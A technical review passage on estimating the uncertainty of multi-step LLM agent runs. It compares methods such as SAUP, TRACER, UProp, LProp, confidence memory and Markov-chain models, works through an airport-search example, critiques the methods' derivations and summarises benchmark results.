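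Equal weights did about as badly as any others, so the weights are not the main cause of the poor ranking. In many of these settings, the agent's token probabilities were higher in failed runs than in successful ones, and changing a step's weight does not help when a higher score goes with failure.

In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also ran SAUP as a baseline on τ²-bench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. Its AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.67 over the nine pairs of model and domain and averaged 0.56, almost the same as normalised entropy, which has no situational weights. The main text does not explain how they trained SAUP's weights for these tasks, so this is not a clean test of the original method either. In both experiments, SAUP's advantage in question answering did not carry over to customer service.

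### Taking the largest warning sign instead of multiplying

Tayebati and colleagues argue that averages over a run are the wrong tool, because a few critical episodes cause most failures. Their method, TRACER, calculates four signals:

1. How surprising the content words of the message or tool call are.
2. How closely the agent's turn repeats one of its recent turns.
3. How poorly a tool's result matches the call that produced it.
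4. How poorly the customer's reply matches the agent's message.

TRACER scales these signals and takes the largest as the step's risk, so a confident agent that repeats itself can still get a high value. In SAUP, the warning sign only multiplies the agent's uncertainty, so it has little effect when that uncertainty is near zero. TRACER then scores the run as a weighted average of the mean risk of the riskiest steps and the single highest risk. For the 40-step run with one step at 1.0 and the rest at 0.2, the mean of the worst tenth is 0.40. Weighting that mean and the highest risk equally gives 0.70, compared with 0.25 for the unweighted root mean square.

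On the same nine pairs, TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 and averaged 0.73, the highest of all the methods in every pair. A version that multiplied the signals within each step averaged 0.64 and did worse than taking their maximum in all nine. This fits the idea that multiplication hides a confident agent's mistakes. However, the reported variants change only how the signals combine within a step, so they don't test the original argument that focusing on the worst steps works better than averaging over all of them.

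TRACER may also work less well elsewhere. Tayebati and colleagues tuned the five settings behind its signals and averages on separate validation runs, so a new domain may again need runs with known outcomes. The highest risk in a run also tends to rise with the number of steps, for the same reason that the minimum confidence falls, and their comparison has no baseline based on length. In Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, which used other models on the same benchmark, a baseline using only the number of turns averaged 0.66.

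*GRUET* (2026) also selects steps, but by their position in the run or the size of their uncertainty scores. It studied the uncertainty of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on software-repair tasks from SWE-bench and found that the position and size of the scores differed between correct and incorrect runs. It therefore proposes scoring a run from its opening turns, its closing turns or its highest values. This needs no step labels, but someone must still choose which part of the run to use, and the best choice on τ²-bench varied with the model and the domain.

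## How much uncertainty does a step inherit from earlier steps?

SAUP gives more weight to steps where a run seems to have gone off course, but it does not separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty passed on by earlier ones. In the flight change, the agent may be sure which departure to choose from the list in front of it, even though it would have chosen a different one if it had searched the other airport. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) use information theory in *UProp* to measure this *inherited uncertainty*, which they call extrinsic.

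### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a choice is the average of −log p over the options, with each option weighted by its own probability p:

H(Y) = −Σ p log p

Suppose, as before, that the agent searches airport A with probability 0.6 and airport B with probability 0.4, so the entropy of the first decision, H(Y₁), is 0.67. The agent then picks the earliest flight on the list with probability 0.9 and the next one with probability 0.1, whichever airport it searched. Once we know the airport, the entropy of the second decision, called the *conditional entropy* H(Y₂ | Y₁), is 0.33.

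Someone who doesn't know which airport the agent searched has to consider four flights, with probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.36 and 0.04. Their entropy, H(Y₂), is 1.00. Learning the airport therefore removes 0.67 of the uncertainty about the flight, and this reduction is the *mutual information* between the two decisions:

I(Y₁; Y₂) = H(Y₂) − H(Y₂ | Y₁)

The mutual information here equals the entropy of the first decision, because the flight reveals the airport. It would be 0 if the second decision were instead whether to confirm the change by email or text, and the agent chose between them with the same probabilities after either search.

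Entropy also has a chain rule, but we add the terms instead of multiplying them as we do for success probabilities. The entropy of the two decisions together, their *joint entropy*, is H(Y₁) + H(Y₂ | Y₁) = 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.00. Like the rule for probabilities, the entropy rule does not require the steps to be independent.

### Query, action and observation terms

Oh and colleagues use this chain rule to define the uncertainty of a whole run:

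U(run) = U(query) + Σ (for t = 1 to T) of [U(action t | context so far) + U(observation t | action t, state)]

U can be the entropy or the negative log-probability of what happened, since the chain rule holds for both. The query term covers the task's specification and the different ways a customer might open the conversation, such as naming a city when she means one of its airports. The action terms cover the agent's choices, and the observation terms cover what tools and people send back. If the query and the observations were certain, the total uncertainty in the two-step example would be 1.00, all from actions.

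Methods for single answers estimate only one action term. Entropy cannot be negative, so leaving out the other terms can only make the total too low. In practice, most of the omitted terms are hard to estimate. Oh and colleagues found that the agent's own model poorly estimates how likely a customer's message is. A separate model, asked to act as an impartial observer and predict the next message, came closer in many cases.

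Like the product, the plain sum counts a clarifying question against the run, even when the answer settles a doubt. Oh and colleagues therefore propose a version in which steps that gather information and are well grounded in the conversation reduce the total. Each of these steps subtracts the mutual information between the new observation and the original request, given the rest of the conversation. Every other step adds its action and observation terms as before.

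They offer this version as a prototype. It needs a classifier to decide which actions count as informative and an estimate of mutual information over free text, which they describe as notoriously difficult to obtain.

### Intrinsic and inherited parts

UProp uses mutual information in the opposite direction, adding it to the uncertainty of each step. Duan and colleagues split the entropy of the decision at step t into two parts:

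H(Y_t) = H(Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}) + Σ (for i = 1 to t − 1) of I(Y_t; Y_i | Y_{i+1}, …, Y_{t−1})

The conditional entropy is the *intrinsic* uncertainty, which remains when the earlier decisions are known. The sum is the *inherited* uncertainty. Each of its terms measures how much knowing decision i reduces our uncertainty about decision t once we know the decisions in between. In the two-step example, the second decision has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.33 and an inherited uncertainty of 0.67.

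The equation has no observations in it because Duan and colleagues assume that the same decisions always lead to the same observations. That is reasonable for a fixed database but not for a conversation with a customer. Lin and colleagues point out that when observations can vary, summing the action entropies alone does not give the entropy of the agent's actions. For example, suppose the agent asks customers which airport they want, half say A and half say B, and the agent always does as they ask. Its actions have no entropy given the conversation, so the sum is 0. But across customers, the entropy of its actions is 0.69.

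### Does the total count the same doubt twice?

Duan and colleagues define the total uncertainty of a run as its joint entropy, which by the chain rule is the sum of the intrinsic parts. They then estimate it by adding the intrinsic *and* the inherited parts of every step. The two totals differ in the two-step example:

| Total | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy | 0.67 + 0.33 | 1.00 |
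| Intrinsic plus inherited parts | 0.67 + (0.33 + 0.67) | 1.67 |

The larger total counts the doubt about the airport twice, once when the agent chooses the airport and again when it chooses the flight.

Their Theorem 1 states that the estimate converges to the joint entropy as the number of sampled runs grows. The proof, in an appendix, correctly shows that the sum of the two parts at step t, averaged over runs, is H(Y_t), the entropy of that decision without knowledge of the earlier ones. It then adds these entropies over all steps and equates the total with the joint entropy. The two are equal only if the steps are independent, in which case every inherited term is 0 and there is nothing to propagate. Otherwise, the total is too high by the sum of the inherited terms.

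In long runs, the sum of the steps' marginal entropies can be much larger than the joint entropy. Suppose the agent chooses an airport and then takes ten more steps that all name that airport and involve no other choice. It has made one uncertain decision, so the joint entropy is 0.67, but the 11 marginal entropies sum to 7.4.

Counting a doubt more than once could still be useful in a score that only ranks runs. Adding the mutual information would give more weight to decisions that many later steps depend on, such as which airport to use, than to decisions that affect almost nothing later, such as whether to send an email or a text. This weighting is reasonable even though the result isn't the entropy of the run, but it works only if the estimate captures which later steps depend on which decisions.

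### Sampling runs with alternatives at each step

Exact mutual information is out of reach, because it requires knowing what the agent would have done after every possible sequence of earlier decisions. UProp instead samples a limited number of runs, with alternatives at each step:

1. Sample ten candidate decisions for step 1 from the agent's model.
2. Pick one of them at random, carry it out and record the observation.
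3. Sample ten candidates for the next step from the new context, pick one, and continue until the agent gives a final answer.
4. Repeat the whole procedure until there are ten runs.

At these default settings, each step takes 10 × 10 = 100 model calls. A five-step flight change would need 500, compared with five for a single attempt. Duan and colleagues tested UProp on operating-system tasks that involve about 1,200 turns in total, so scoring every turn once takes roughly 120,000 calls per model. The ten candidates at a step share the same context, so they may take less computation than ten separate calls, but the model still has to write each one.

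The sampled runs also need an environment where the agent can repeat its actions. Scoring the flight change would mean changing the booking up to ten times, which is possible in a test environment but not on the airline's real system.

Duan and colleagues also varied the number of runs and the number of candidates per step from two to ten, one at a time. UProp still beat the baselines in most of these settings. Two runs with ten candidates would need 20 calls per step, a fifth of the default number.

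UProp scores an answer from a separate attempt in which the model always picks the most probable token. By default, it averages only over the sampled runs that end in that answer. If only one run does, the score depends on that run alone, and if none do, the formula is undefined. The score doesn't depend on the share of runs that reached the answer, although an answer that nine of ten runs agree on is probably more reliable than one that appeared once.

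### The current step cancels out

The inherited part is the harder one to estimate. For a run that searched airport A, the exact inherited uncertainty of the next decision is the average of

log [ p(next decision | airport A) / p(next decision) ]

over the decisions that the agent might make after that search. Duan and colleagues call this the *pointwise mutual information*. In the example it is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 after airport A and log(1/0.4) = 0.92 after airport B. Weighted by how often the agent searches each airport, these average 0.67, which is the mutual information.

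The denominator, p(next decision), is the problem, since it covers runs that searched the other airport too. UProp replaces it with an approximation:

p(next decision) ≈ p(next decision | airport A) × Σ (over the candidates n) of K(d_n)

Here d_n is the distance between candidate n at the *previous* step and the decision that the agent carried out there. K is a Gaussian kernel, a function that is largest when the distance is 0 and falls off quickly as the distance grows. The probability of the next decision given airport A now appears both above and below the line in the ratio, so it cancels:

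inherited uncertainty ≈ −log Σ K(d_n)

This expression no longer depends on the current step. It measures only how varied the candidates were at the earlier step, so it cannot show whether the current step depends on that earlier decision. It gives the choice between email and text the same inherited uncertainty as the choice of flight, although the true value for the choice between email and text is 0.

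Assume that the kernel is 1 for identical decisions and nearly 0 for very different ones, and that UProp averages over the candidates. If six of ten candidates searched airport A and the run did too, the estimate is −log 0.6 = 0.51. That is correct for the choice of flight, which depends completely on the airport. A later step can inherit at most −log of an earlier decision's probability, so UProp treats every later step as if it depended on every earlier decision about as strongly as possible.

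Duan and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that the approximation converges to the true value if similar earlier decisions lead to similar next steps. The email example meets this condition because the next step is the same after every search. But the estimate stays at 0.51 no matter how many samples one takes, so the theorem cannot hold in general.

The kernel as printed also passes on uncertainty from an earlier step with no variety, although Duan and colleagues write that such a step passes on none. The kernel includes the constant 1/√(2π) raised to the power of the number of candidates, so ten identical candidates give an inherited uncertainty of about 6.9 instead of 0, and more candidates make it larger. Dropping the constant and averaging over the candidates would fix this. Their code may do so, but they don't mention it in the paper.

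The distance measure also affects which actions count as different decisions. UProp compares the text of actions by approximate string matching, because checking their meaning with another model would be too slow for so many samples. It treats searches for flights on 12 May and 13 May as almost the same decision because they differ by one character. It also counts two terminal commands as different decisions if their text is very different, even when they list the same files.

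Since the current step drops out, the sum over a run counts each step's variety again at every later step. Before any normalisation, UProp therefore roughly adds up the steps' uncertainty with weights that fall from T at the first step to 1 at the last. An average with the same falling weights gave very uneven results in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests.

### How length normalisation changes the score

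Longer runs accumulate more inherited terms, so Duan and colleagues divide each run's total by

λ = Σ (for t = 1 to T) of σ_t, where σ_t = 1 + inherited_t / intrinsic_t

Each step's total uncertainty is its intrinsic uncertainty times σ_t, so the score for a run becomes

Σ (σ_t × intrinsic_t) / Σ σ_t

The score is a weighted average of the steps' *intrinsic* uncertainties, and inherited uncertainty only sets the weights. The score therefore always lies between the lowest and highest intrinsic uncertainty in the run. If every step has the same intrinsic uncertainty, inherited uncertainty doesn't affect the score.

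Inherited uncertainty can even make a run look safer. The table shows the formula applied to the two-step example, using the exact inherited values instead of UProp's approximation.

| Second decision | Intrinsic, step 1 | Intrinsic, step 2 | Inherited, step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the airport | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flight, after searching airport A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
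| Flight, after searching airport B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The second step gets more weight the more uncertainty it inherits, and it has less entropy of its own than the first step. The run that searched the less likely airport therefore gets the lowest uncertainty score. The effect reverses if later steps have more entropy of their own than earlier ones. A step with almost no entropy that follows uncertain steps gets a very large weight and can pull the whole score close to 0.

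Duan and colleagues add inherited uncertainty to the UProp score so that uncertainty in early steps counts for more, but dividing by λ removes most of that effect and can reverse it. UProp might still rank runs well, but its derivation does not explain why it should.

### Entropy and correctness

Even an exact joint entropy would not be a trajectory confidence. Suppose again that the agent searches airport A in 60% of runs and airport B in the rest. Whether that is risky depends on what the traveller wants:

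| Airport that suits her | Entropy of the search | Chance that the search is right |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Only A | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Only B | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.0 |

Entropy depends only on how the agent spreads its choices, so it is the same in all four cases. An agent that always searched airport B would have an entropy of 0, whether or not B was the right airport. Lin and colleagues make the same point about whole runs, noting that a sum of step entropies is well defined but that a high-entropy step can be safe and a low-entropy step can be wrong.

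Adding entropies over a long run makes the problem worse. If an agent chooses evenly among six equally good options at each of 20 steps, its joint entropy is 20 × 1.79 ≈ 36 nats, though no choice can harm the result. An agent that takes the same steps in every run, including a fatal mistake, has a joint entropy of 0. UProp's intrinsic part also increases with variety in wording, because it is the predictive entropy of the sampled text and does not group samples by meaning.

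Oh and colleagues require a good measure of a run's uncertainty to be lower on average for successful runs than for failed ones. The chain rule does not guarantee this. On τ²-bench, their plots of the agent's average action uncertainty over the course of a run were hard to tell apart for successful and failed runs. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, which could happen if an agent settled on a wrong diagnosis and stopped considering others.

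### Results on terminal tasks and question answering

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on two sets of tasks. AgentBench-OS has 144 tasks in a Linux terminal, such as counting the files in a directory. For StrategyQA, they drew 200 yes-or-no questions at random and let the agent search Wikipedia. As baselines, they applied seven uncertainty methods for single answers to every step of the same sampled runs, then combined each method's step scores by the mean or the root mean square. The table gives AUROC values. For the best baseline, it shows the result from whichever of the two rules did better.

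| Tasks and model | Predictive entropy, mean | Best baseline | UProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench-OS, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.781 |
| AgentBench-OS, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| AgentBench-OS, Gemma 2 27B | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.814 |
| AgentBench-OS, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.724 | 0.729 | 0.767 |
| AgentBench-OS, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.704 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.544 |
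| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.604 |
| StrategyQA, Gemma 2 27B | 0.669 | 0.714 | 0.766 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.559 | 0.578 | 0.607 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.617 |

UProp beat the best baseline in seven of the ten settings. Averaged over the models, its AUROC on AgentBench-OS was 0.771, against 0.748 for predictive entropy, the best single baseline. On StrategyQA, UProp scored 0.628 and the baseline 0.593, or 0.597 when taking the root mean square.

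Much of UProp's lead comes from Gemma. Without it, UProp's average AUROC advantage over predictive entropy falls to about 0.016 on AgentBench-OS and 0.019 on StrategyQA. With so few tasks, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The methods are scored on the same runs, so the differences between them are less noisy, but the tables give no confidence intervals. No baseline uses only the number of steps, so the results don't show whether UProp adds information beyond the length of the run.

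A measure of *selective prediction* gave similar results on StrategyQA. It averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as one discards more and more of the most uncertain ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, UProp scored 76.4 and predictive entropy 75.1. On AgentBench-OS, Duan and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each task and kept the one with the lowest uncertainty. Choosing answers with UProp raised the success rate more than choosing them with any baseline.

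### How much does the inherited part contribute?

To separate the two parts, Duan and colleagues removed each in turn on AgentBench-OS:

| Model | Full UProp | Without the inherited part | Without the intrinsic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.770 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.717 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.813 | 0.765 | 0.794 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.704 | 0.652 | 0.684 |

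Removing the inherited part lowered performance by 0.053 on average, and removing the intrinsic part lowered it by 0.032. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the only model for which the intrinsic part mattered more. Duan and colleagues conclude that the inherited part is essential.

The size of that loss is doubtful, though. Without its inherited part, UProp's formula reduces to the mean predictive entropy of the steps, which is also one of the baselines, so the two should score the same. But the baseline averaged 0.748, and UProp without its inherited part averaged 0.718. The paper does not explain the gap, which may come from different sampled runs or different normalisation. Measured against the baseline, the inherited part adds about 0.023 instead of 0.053.

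The inherited part did well on its own, averaging 0.740. Since it measures how varied the agent's earlier actions were, this suggests that runs fail more often when the agent keeps considering different actions. It doesn't show that uncertainty passes from one step to the next.

Duan and colleagues also report that most of the uncertainty is intrinsic in the first few steps and inherited afterwards. At late steps, GPT-4.1-Nano had a smaller inherited share than the other models, which they read as a sign of more stable decisions.

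The inherited share of uncertainty grows over a task partly because of how UProp calculates it. The first step inherits nothing, and each later step adds one more term to the inherited sum, while the intrinsic part remains a single term. Suppose an agent has an intrinsic uncertainty of 2.0 at every step and inherits 0.5 from each earlier step. The inherited share is 20% at step 2, 50% at step 5 and 69% at step 10, although neither value changes. A step's true inherited uncertainty cannot exceed its total entropy, but UProp's sum has no such limit.

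### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who proposed competing methods have since tested UProp on other tasks and found weaker results. They had an interest in their own methods winning, and small differences in setup can affect the results.

*From Sequence to Structure* reports the broadest of these tests, covering six open models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA. Averaged over the models, UProp's AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for both entropy and sequence probability and 0.67 for both SAUP and TRACER. UProp beat entropy for every model, but only by 0.003 for MiniMax-M2.7.

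Results differ widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. With GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, UProp scored 0.72 and entropy scored 0.49. With the same model on Terminal-Bench 2, UProp scored 0.34, so its ranking was much worse than guessing. Sequence probability scored 0.30 there, and entropy scored 0.50. The main text does not give the number of runs and candidates used for UProp, which affect how much compute it needs and how sharp its kernel is.

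*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested UProp in a different situation, where one model forms an answer from private evidence and passes it to another model that receives new evidence. With Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, UProp's AUROC was 0.56 and 0.58 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.46 and 0.52 on StrategyQA. Duan and colleagues designed UProp for a single agent that continues its own run, so it may be poorly suited to this setting. Shi and colleagues also object that UProp measures inherited uncertainty but provides no way to revise an earlier belief when new evidence arrives.

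*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes a method for systems of several agents, but could apply UProp only to agents that work one after another. Its method did better than UProp on a set of medical questions and was much faster because it needs no repeated sampling.

UProp also needs repeated samples or token probabilities, which limits its use with commercial models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* raises this objection to both UProp and SAUP. With enough budget for sampling, someone could calculate the inherited part without token probabilities, because it needs only the text of the sampled actions. The intrinsic part would then need a substitute, such as an entropy based on how often each action appears among the samples.

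## Can the passing of errors from step to step be modelled directly?

UProp estimates how much uncertainty a step inherits, but that estimate only helps whoever monitors the run, because the agent's next step still starts from the text of the earlier ones. In the flight change, the list of departures doesn't show that the agent was only 0.60 sure of the search. Several research groups have tried to carry this uncertainty forward, either by giving it to the next step or by modelling how errors spread and get repaired.

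### How doubt disappears between steps

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace the loss of information about uncertainty to the format in which the parts of an agent system exchange results. Suppose the agent's model gives airport A a probability of 0.6 and airport B 0.4, but the search tool accepts only one airport. The agent sends A, exactly as it would if it were 99% sure, so the call doesn't show how sure it was. Shi and colleagues call this *interface collapse*. The result is *confidence laundering*, in which an uncertain decision becomes a complete query or a fluent summary and the next component treats it as reliable because it looks finished.

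At a later step, the agent can still notice that something is wrong, for example if every flight leaves from a town far from the traveller's hotel. Shi and colleagues distinguish this *re-estimation* from propagation. Re-estimation works only if the error has visible effects later, and the agent doesn't learn from it that airport B was nearly as likely, which it would need to know to try B next.

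The argument applies most strictly when one model passes its output to another. A single agent rereads its own context, including any thought in which it wrote that the city has two airports. It also recomputes the same internal activations for that text, so signs of its earlier uncertainty remain available, although it may not use them.

To test whether the doubt can be recovered, Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B answer each HotpotQA question several times. They grouped the answers by meaning and derived an uncertainty label from the groups. They tried to predict the label from the answer alone, a numerical score, a verbal description, or the model's activations. The activations predicted it best. HotpotQA's difficulty ratings were a poor guide to uncertainty, since easy, medium and hard questions produced similar spreads of answers. In another comparison, passing on an uncertainty signal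 reduced the receiving model's overconfidence for every model tested.

The activations' success at predicting the label is unsurprising, because they produce the model's answers and the label measures how much those answers vary, not whether they are wrong. The experiment used single questions, so it shows that an answer doesn't reveal the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't show how often this makes an agent's run fail.

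The proposed remedy is to send a representation of the doubt, which Shi and colleagues call *latent uncertainty*, along with each decision. A small classifier could turn the activations into a risk score, which is simple but again reduces the doubt to one number. A confidence of 0.60 shows that the search is risky, but not whether the next component should ask the traveller or search again. Richer versions would add a few vectors to the next model's input or pass on part of the first model's internal state. These require access to both models' internals, and people can't read the vectors.

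### Passing on the alternatives

LProp, the same group's later method for passing an answer between two models, puts this idea into practice. The first model turns its private evidence into a list of candidate answers. Each candidate has a weight and a vector that summarises the model's internal state about it. A receiver gets this list, the question and new public evidence, but never the private evidence. When new evidence arrives, LProp updates the weights as follows:

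1. Mix the inherited weights b with the probabilities p that the public evidence suggests, giving (1 − α)b + αp.
2. Multiply each result by exp(ρ), where ρ is a learned correction for that candidate, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1.

If α is 0, the update has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(ρ) as the likelihood of the evidence. The traveller's "yes" would again raise the weight on airport A from 0.60 to 0.94. Nobody knows these likelihoods in practice, so LProp learns its corrections from questions with known answers. Its uncertainty estimate is 1 minus the weight of the answer it selects.

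Shi and colleagues compared LProp with SAUP, TRACER, UProp and the memory method of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC for LProp and for the best of the other four in each setting.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, LProp | Qwen3-8B, best other | Mistral-7B, LProp | Mistral-7B, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| StrategyQA | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
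| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

LProp also revised wrong answers, and on BoolQ with Qwen3-8B its final answers scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative. It used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. When Shi and colleagues passed on only the candidates' probabilities, or a 128-token text summary, the receiver corrected fewer errors, which supports their claim that passing on a number alone loses useful information.

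LProp has an advantage in this comparison, however, because it trains on correct answers for the chosen model and type of question, while UProp uses none. LProp's tests also simplify what agents do, since a question can have a short list of candidate answers, but an agent that is writing code or talking to a customer has no such list for its next action. LProp's weights are probabilities, but the reported results measure ranking, not calibration. Using LProp with a different model would require new training and access to that model's activations.

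### Keeping confidence in the agent's memory

A simpler option is to keep a written record of the agent's uncertainty in its context. In the forward method of Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks the agent at every step for an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason for that confidence. All three stay in the context next to the observation. After the flight search, the context might contain "0.60, because the city has two airports and I guessed which one she meant". The agent sees this note when it chooses a flight, which should make it more likely to ask the traveller before it changes the booking. No rule forces it to ask, so the method relies on the model's attention to the note to change its behaviour.

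They define the target as the probability that the run has no critical error up to the current step, estimated from the same probability at the previous step and the current action. The model makes this estimate without a formula, by reading its earlier confidences and writing a new one. The method therefore makes no assumption about how errors depend on one another, but nothing ensures that the model accounts for the dependence correctly. If the model does, its latest confidence already covers the run so far and should not be multiplied by the earlier ones.

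The table compares the plain agent's calibration errors on ALFWorld and WebShop, given earlier, with those of an agent that keeps this memory. It also lists Brier scores.

| Task and rule | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, memory | Brier score, plain | Brier score, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, last step | 0.306 | 0.109 | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| ALFWorld, mean | 0.286 | 0.160 | 0.272 | 0.222 |
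| WebShop, last step | 0.335 | 0.185 | 0.288 | 0.245 |
| WebShop, mean | 0.342 | 0.221 | 0.305 | 0.228 |

Calibration improved much more than the Brier score. The last confidence on WebShop had a Brier score of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 that comes from forecasting 0.5 for every run. The memory seems to have brought the confidences closer to the average success rate without separating successful runs from failed ones very well. Some of the improvement in calibration could also come from the notes helping an overconfident agent succeed more often, which improves calibration even if its stated confidences stay the same.

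Zhang and colleagues combine the memory with a second mechanism. If the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, it discards its proposed action and generates three new proposals, using its reason for the low confidence as a guide to what needs fixing. Each distinct action's score is the sum of its confidences divided by three, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Suppose two proposals are to ask the traveller, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to book immediately, with a confidence of 0.95. Asking scores 0.57 and booking scores 0.32, so the agent asks. On ALFWorld, adding this mechanism to the memory raised the calibration error of the last confidence from 0.109 to 0.174 but left its Brier score almost unchanged.

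The method needs no labelled steps, although Zhang and colleagues use validation runs to set the threshold. Its output looks like a probability, but its quality depends on how well the model can state its confidence. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the method had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.70 with Qwen3-8B. With Mistral-7B, it scored between 0.37 and 0.42 on three of the four question sets, so wrong answers there tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Shi and colleagues also warn that notes can become out of date. If the traveller later confirms the airport, the note about the guess stays in the context and may keep the agent unnecessarily cautious.

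### A Markov chain with two endings

Instead of asking the agent to track its own errors, one can model how runs go wrong and recover. A *Markov chain* describes a run as moving between a few states, with the chance of each move depending only on the current state. Two of the states, success and failure, are *absorbing*, meaning that the run ends there. Suppose a run moves as follows at each step:

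| Current state | Next: on track | Next: off track | Next: success | Next: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Off track | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Let a be the chance of eventual success from on track and b the chance from off track. Each equals the chance of succeeding immediately plus the chance of succeeding from wherever the run goes next:

a = 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.1b

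b = 0.5a + 0.3b

The second equation gives b = 5a/7. Substituting this into the first gives a = 7/9, or 0.78, and b = 5/9, or 0.56.

If going off track always led to failure, the first equation would be a = 0.1 + 0.8a and the chance of success would be 0.50. Recovery therefore adds 0.28. The estimate falls to 0.56 when the run goes off track and rises back to 0.78 when the agent repairs the mistake, whereas a product of fixed step confidences can never increase.

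The same model can account for a step limit. Let Q be the table of moves between the two unfinished states and r the column of chances of immediate success. The chances of success within d steps are then

R(d) = (I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix and each entry of R(d) corresponds to a starting state. A run that starts on track has a 0.36 chance of success within 5 steps, 0.55 within 10 and 0.71 within 20. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ also gives the expected time in each state, which is 7.8 steps on track and 1.1 off track.

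One can use the chain to estimate the effect of a change to the agent. If a new check raised the chance of returning to the track from 0.5 to 0.6, cut the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.1, and changed nothing else, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.78 to 0.875.

### Fitting the chain to recorded runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a procedure called TraceToChain that builds such a model from past runs:

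1. Describe each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code.
2. Group similar steps automatically and treat each group as a state.
3. Count the moves from each state to every other state and to success or failure, then add 1 to every count.
4. Check whether a Markov chain fits the runs, and reject the model if it doesn't.

Adding 1 to each count gives moves that have not yet occurred a probability above zero. If the chain has five unfinished states plus success and failure, and eight recorded visits to one unfinished state include no failures, that state gets a failure probability of 1/(8 + 7), or about 0.07.

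The procedure needs only the final outcome of each run as a label, and it outputs a probability of success. It has two tests of fit. The memory test compares the chain with a model in which each step depends on the previous two steps instead of one, and the timing test compares the predicted and observed times to success. Both are necessary. On 15 simulated data sets in which the next step did depend on the previous two, the timing test detected nothing, while the memory test rejected the chain on all 15.

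On seven simulated collections of runs, the fitted chain predicted the share of unseen runs that would succeed within any given number of steps, with an error of at most 0.053. But a Markov chain had generated those runs, so the result shows only that the procedure can recover a chain when one exists. The paper leaves tests on recorded runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work.

Real runs are likely to be harder to model because the fitted states record what the agent is doing, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry", but not whether it is right. Searching the wrong airport and searching the right one are both tool calls, yet they give very different chances of success. An unnoticed error therefore affects what happens next without appearing in the state, which breaks the Markov assumption. Mixing easy and hard tasks also breaks it, because the current state doesn't record how long the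 run has gone without errors.

With enough runs, the memory test might detect these problems, but rejecting the model would leave the user without an estimate. A hidden Markov model, like the one in SAUP, separates the true condition of a run from its visible signs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists this approach as a natural extension. Estimates for a state are also imprecise when runs rarely visit it. For one agent design, the estimated chance of succeeding directly from the "retry" state was 0.034, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

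### A Bayesian network for a fixed pipeline

Some agent systems send every task through the same stages, such as finding documents and then writing an answer. A *Bayesian network* can model such a system with a variable for each stage, an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another, and a table of each variable's probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. It can also include unobserved variables, such as whether a stage's result was right, along with observable signals of them.

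Suppose the documents are right with probability 0.80. The answer is right with probability 0.90 if the documents are right and 0.20 if they aren't, so it is right with probability 0.76 overall. The model then checks its own answer, and reports low confidence for 20% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If it reports low confidence, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the answer is right from 0.76 to 0.48, and the probability that the documents were right from 0.80 to 0.63. The network has used a signal from the last stage to revise the estimate for the first, which would give the agent a reason to search again before rewriting the answer.

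*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to model a system with a planner, an evaluator that judges the evidence, and a generator that writes the answer. The planner and evaluator are scored by how far repeated samples differ in meaning from the chosen output, and the generator by its P(True). The network's probability table makes the overall result right only if all three stages are right. If there are no arrows between the stages, the network only multiplies the three confidences.

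They tested it on 200 questions from each of two sets. The table compares the network with the generator's signal alone.

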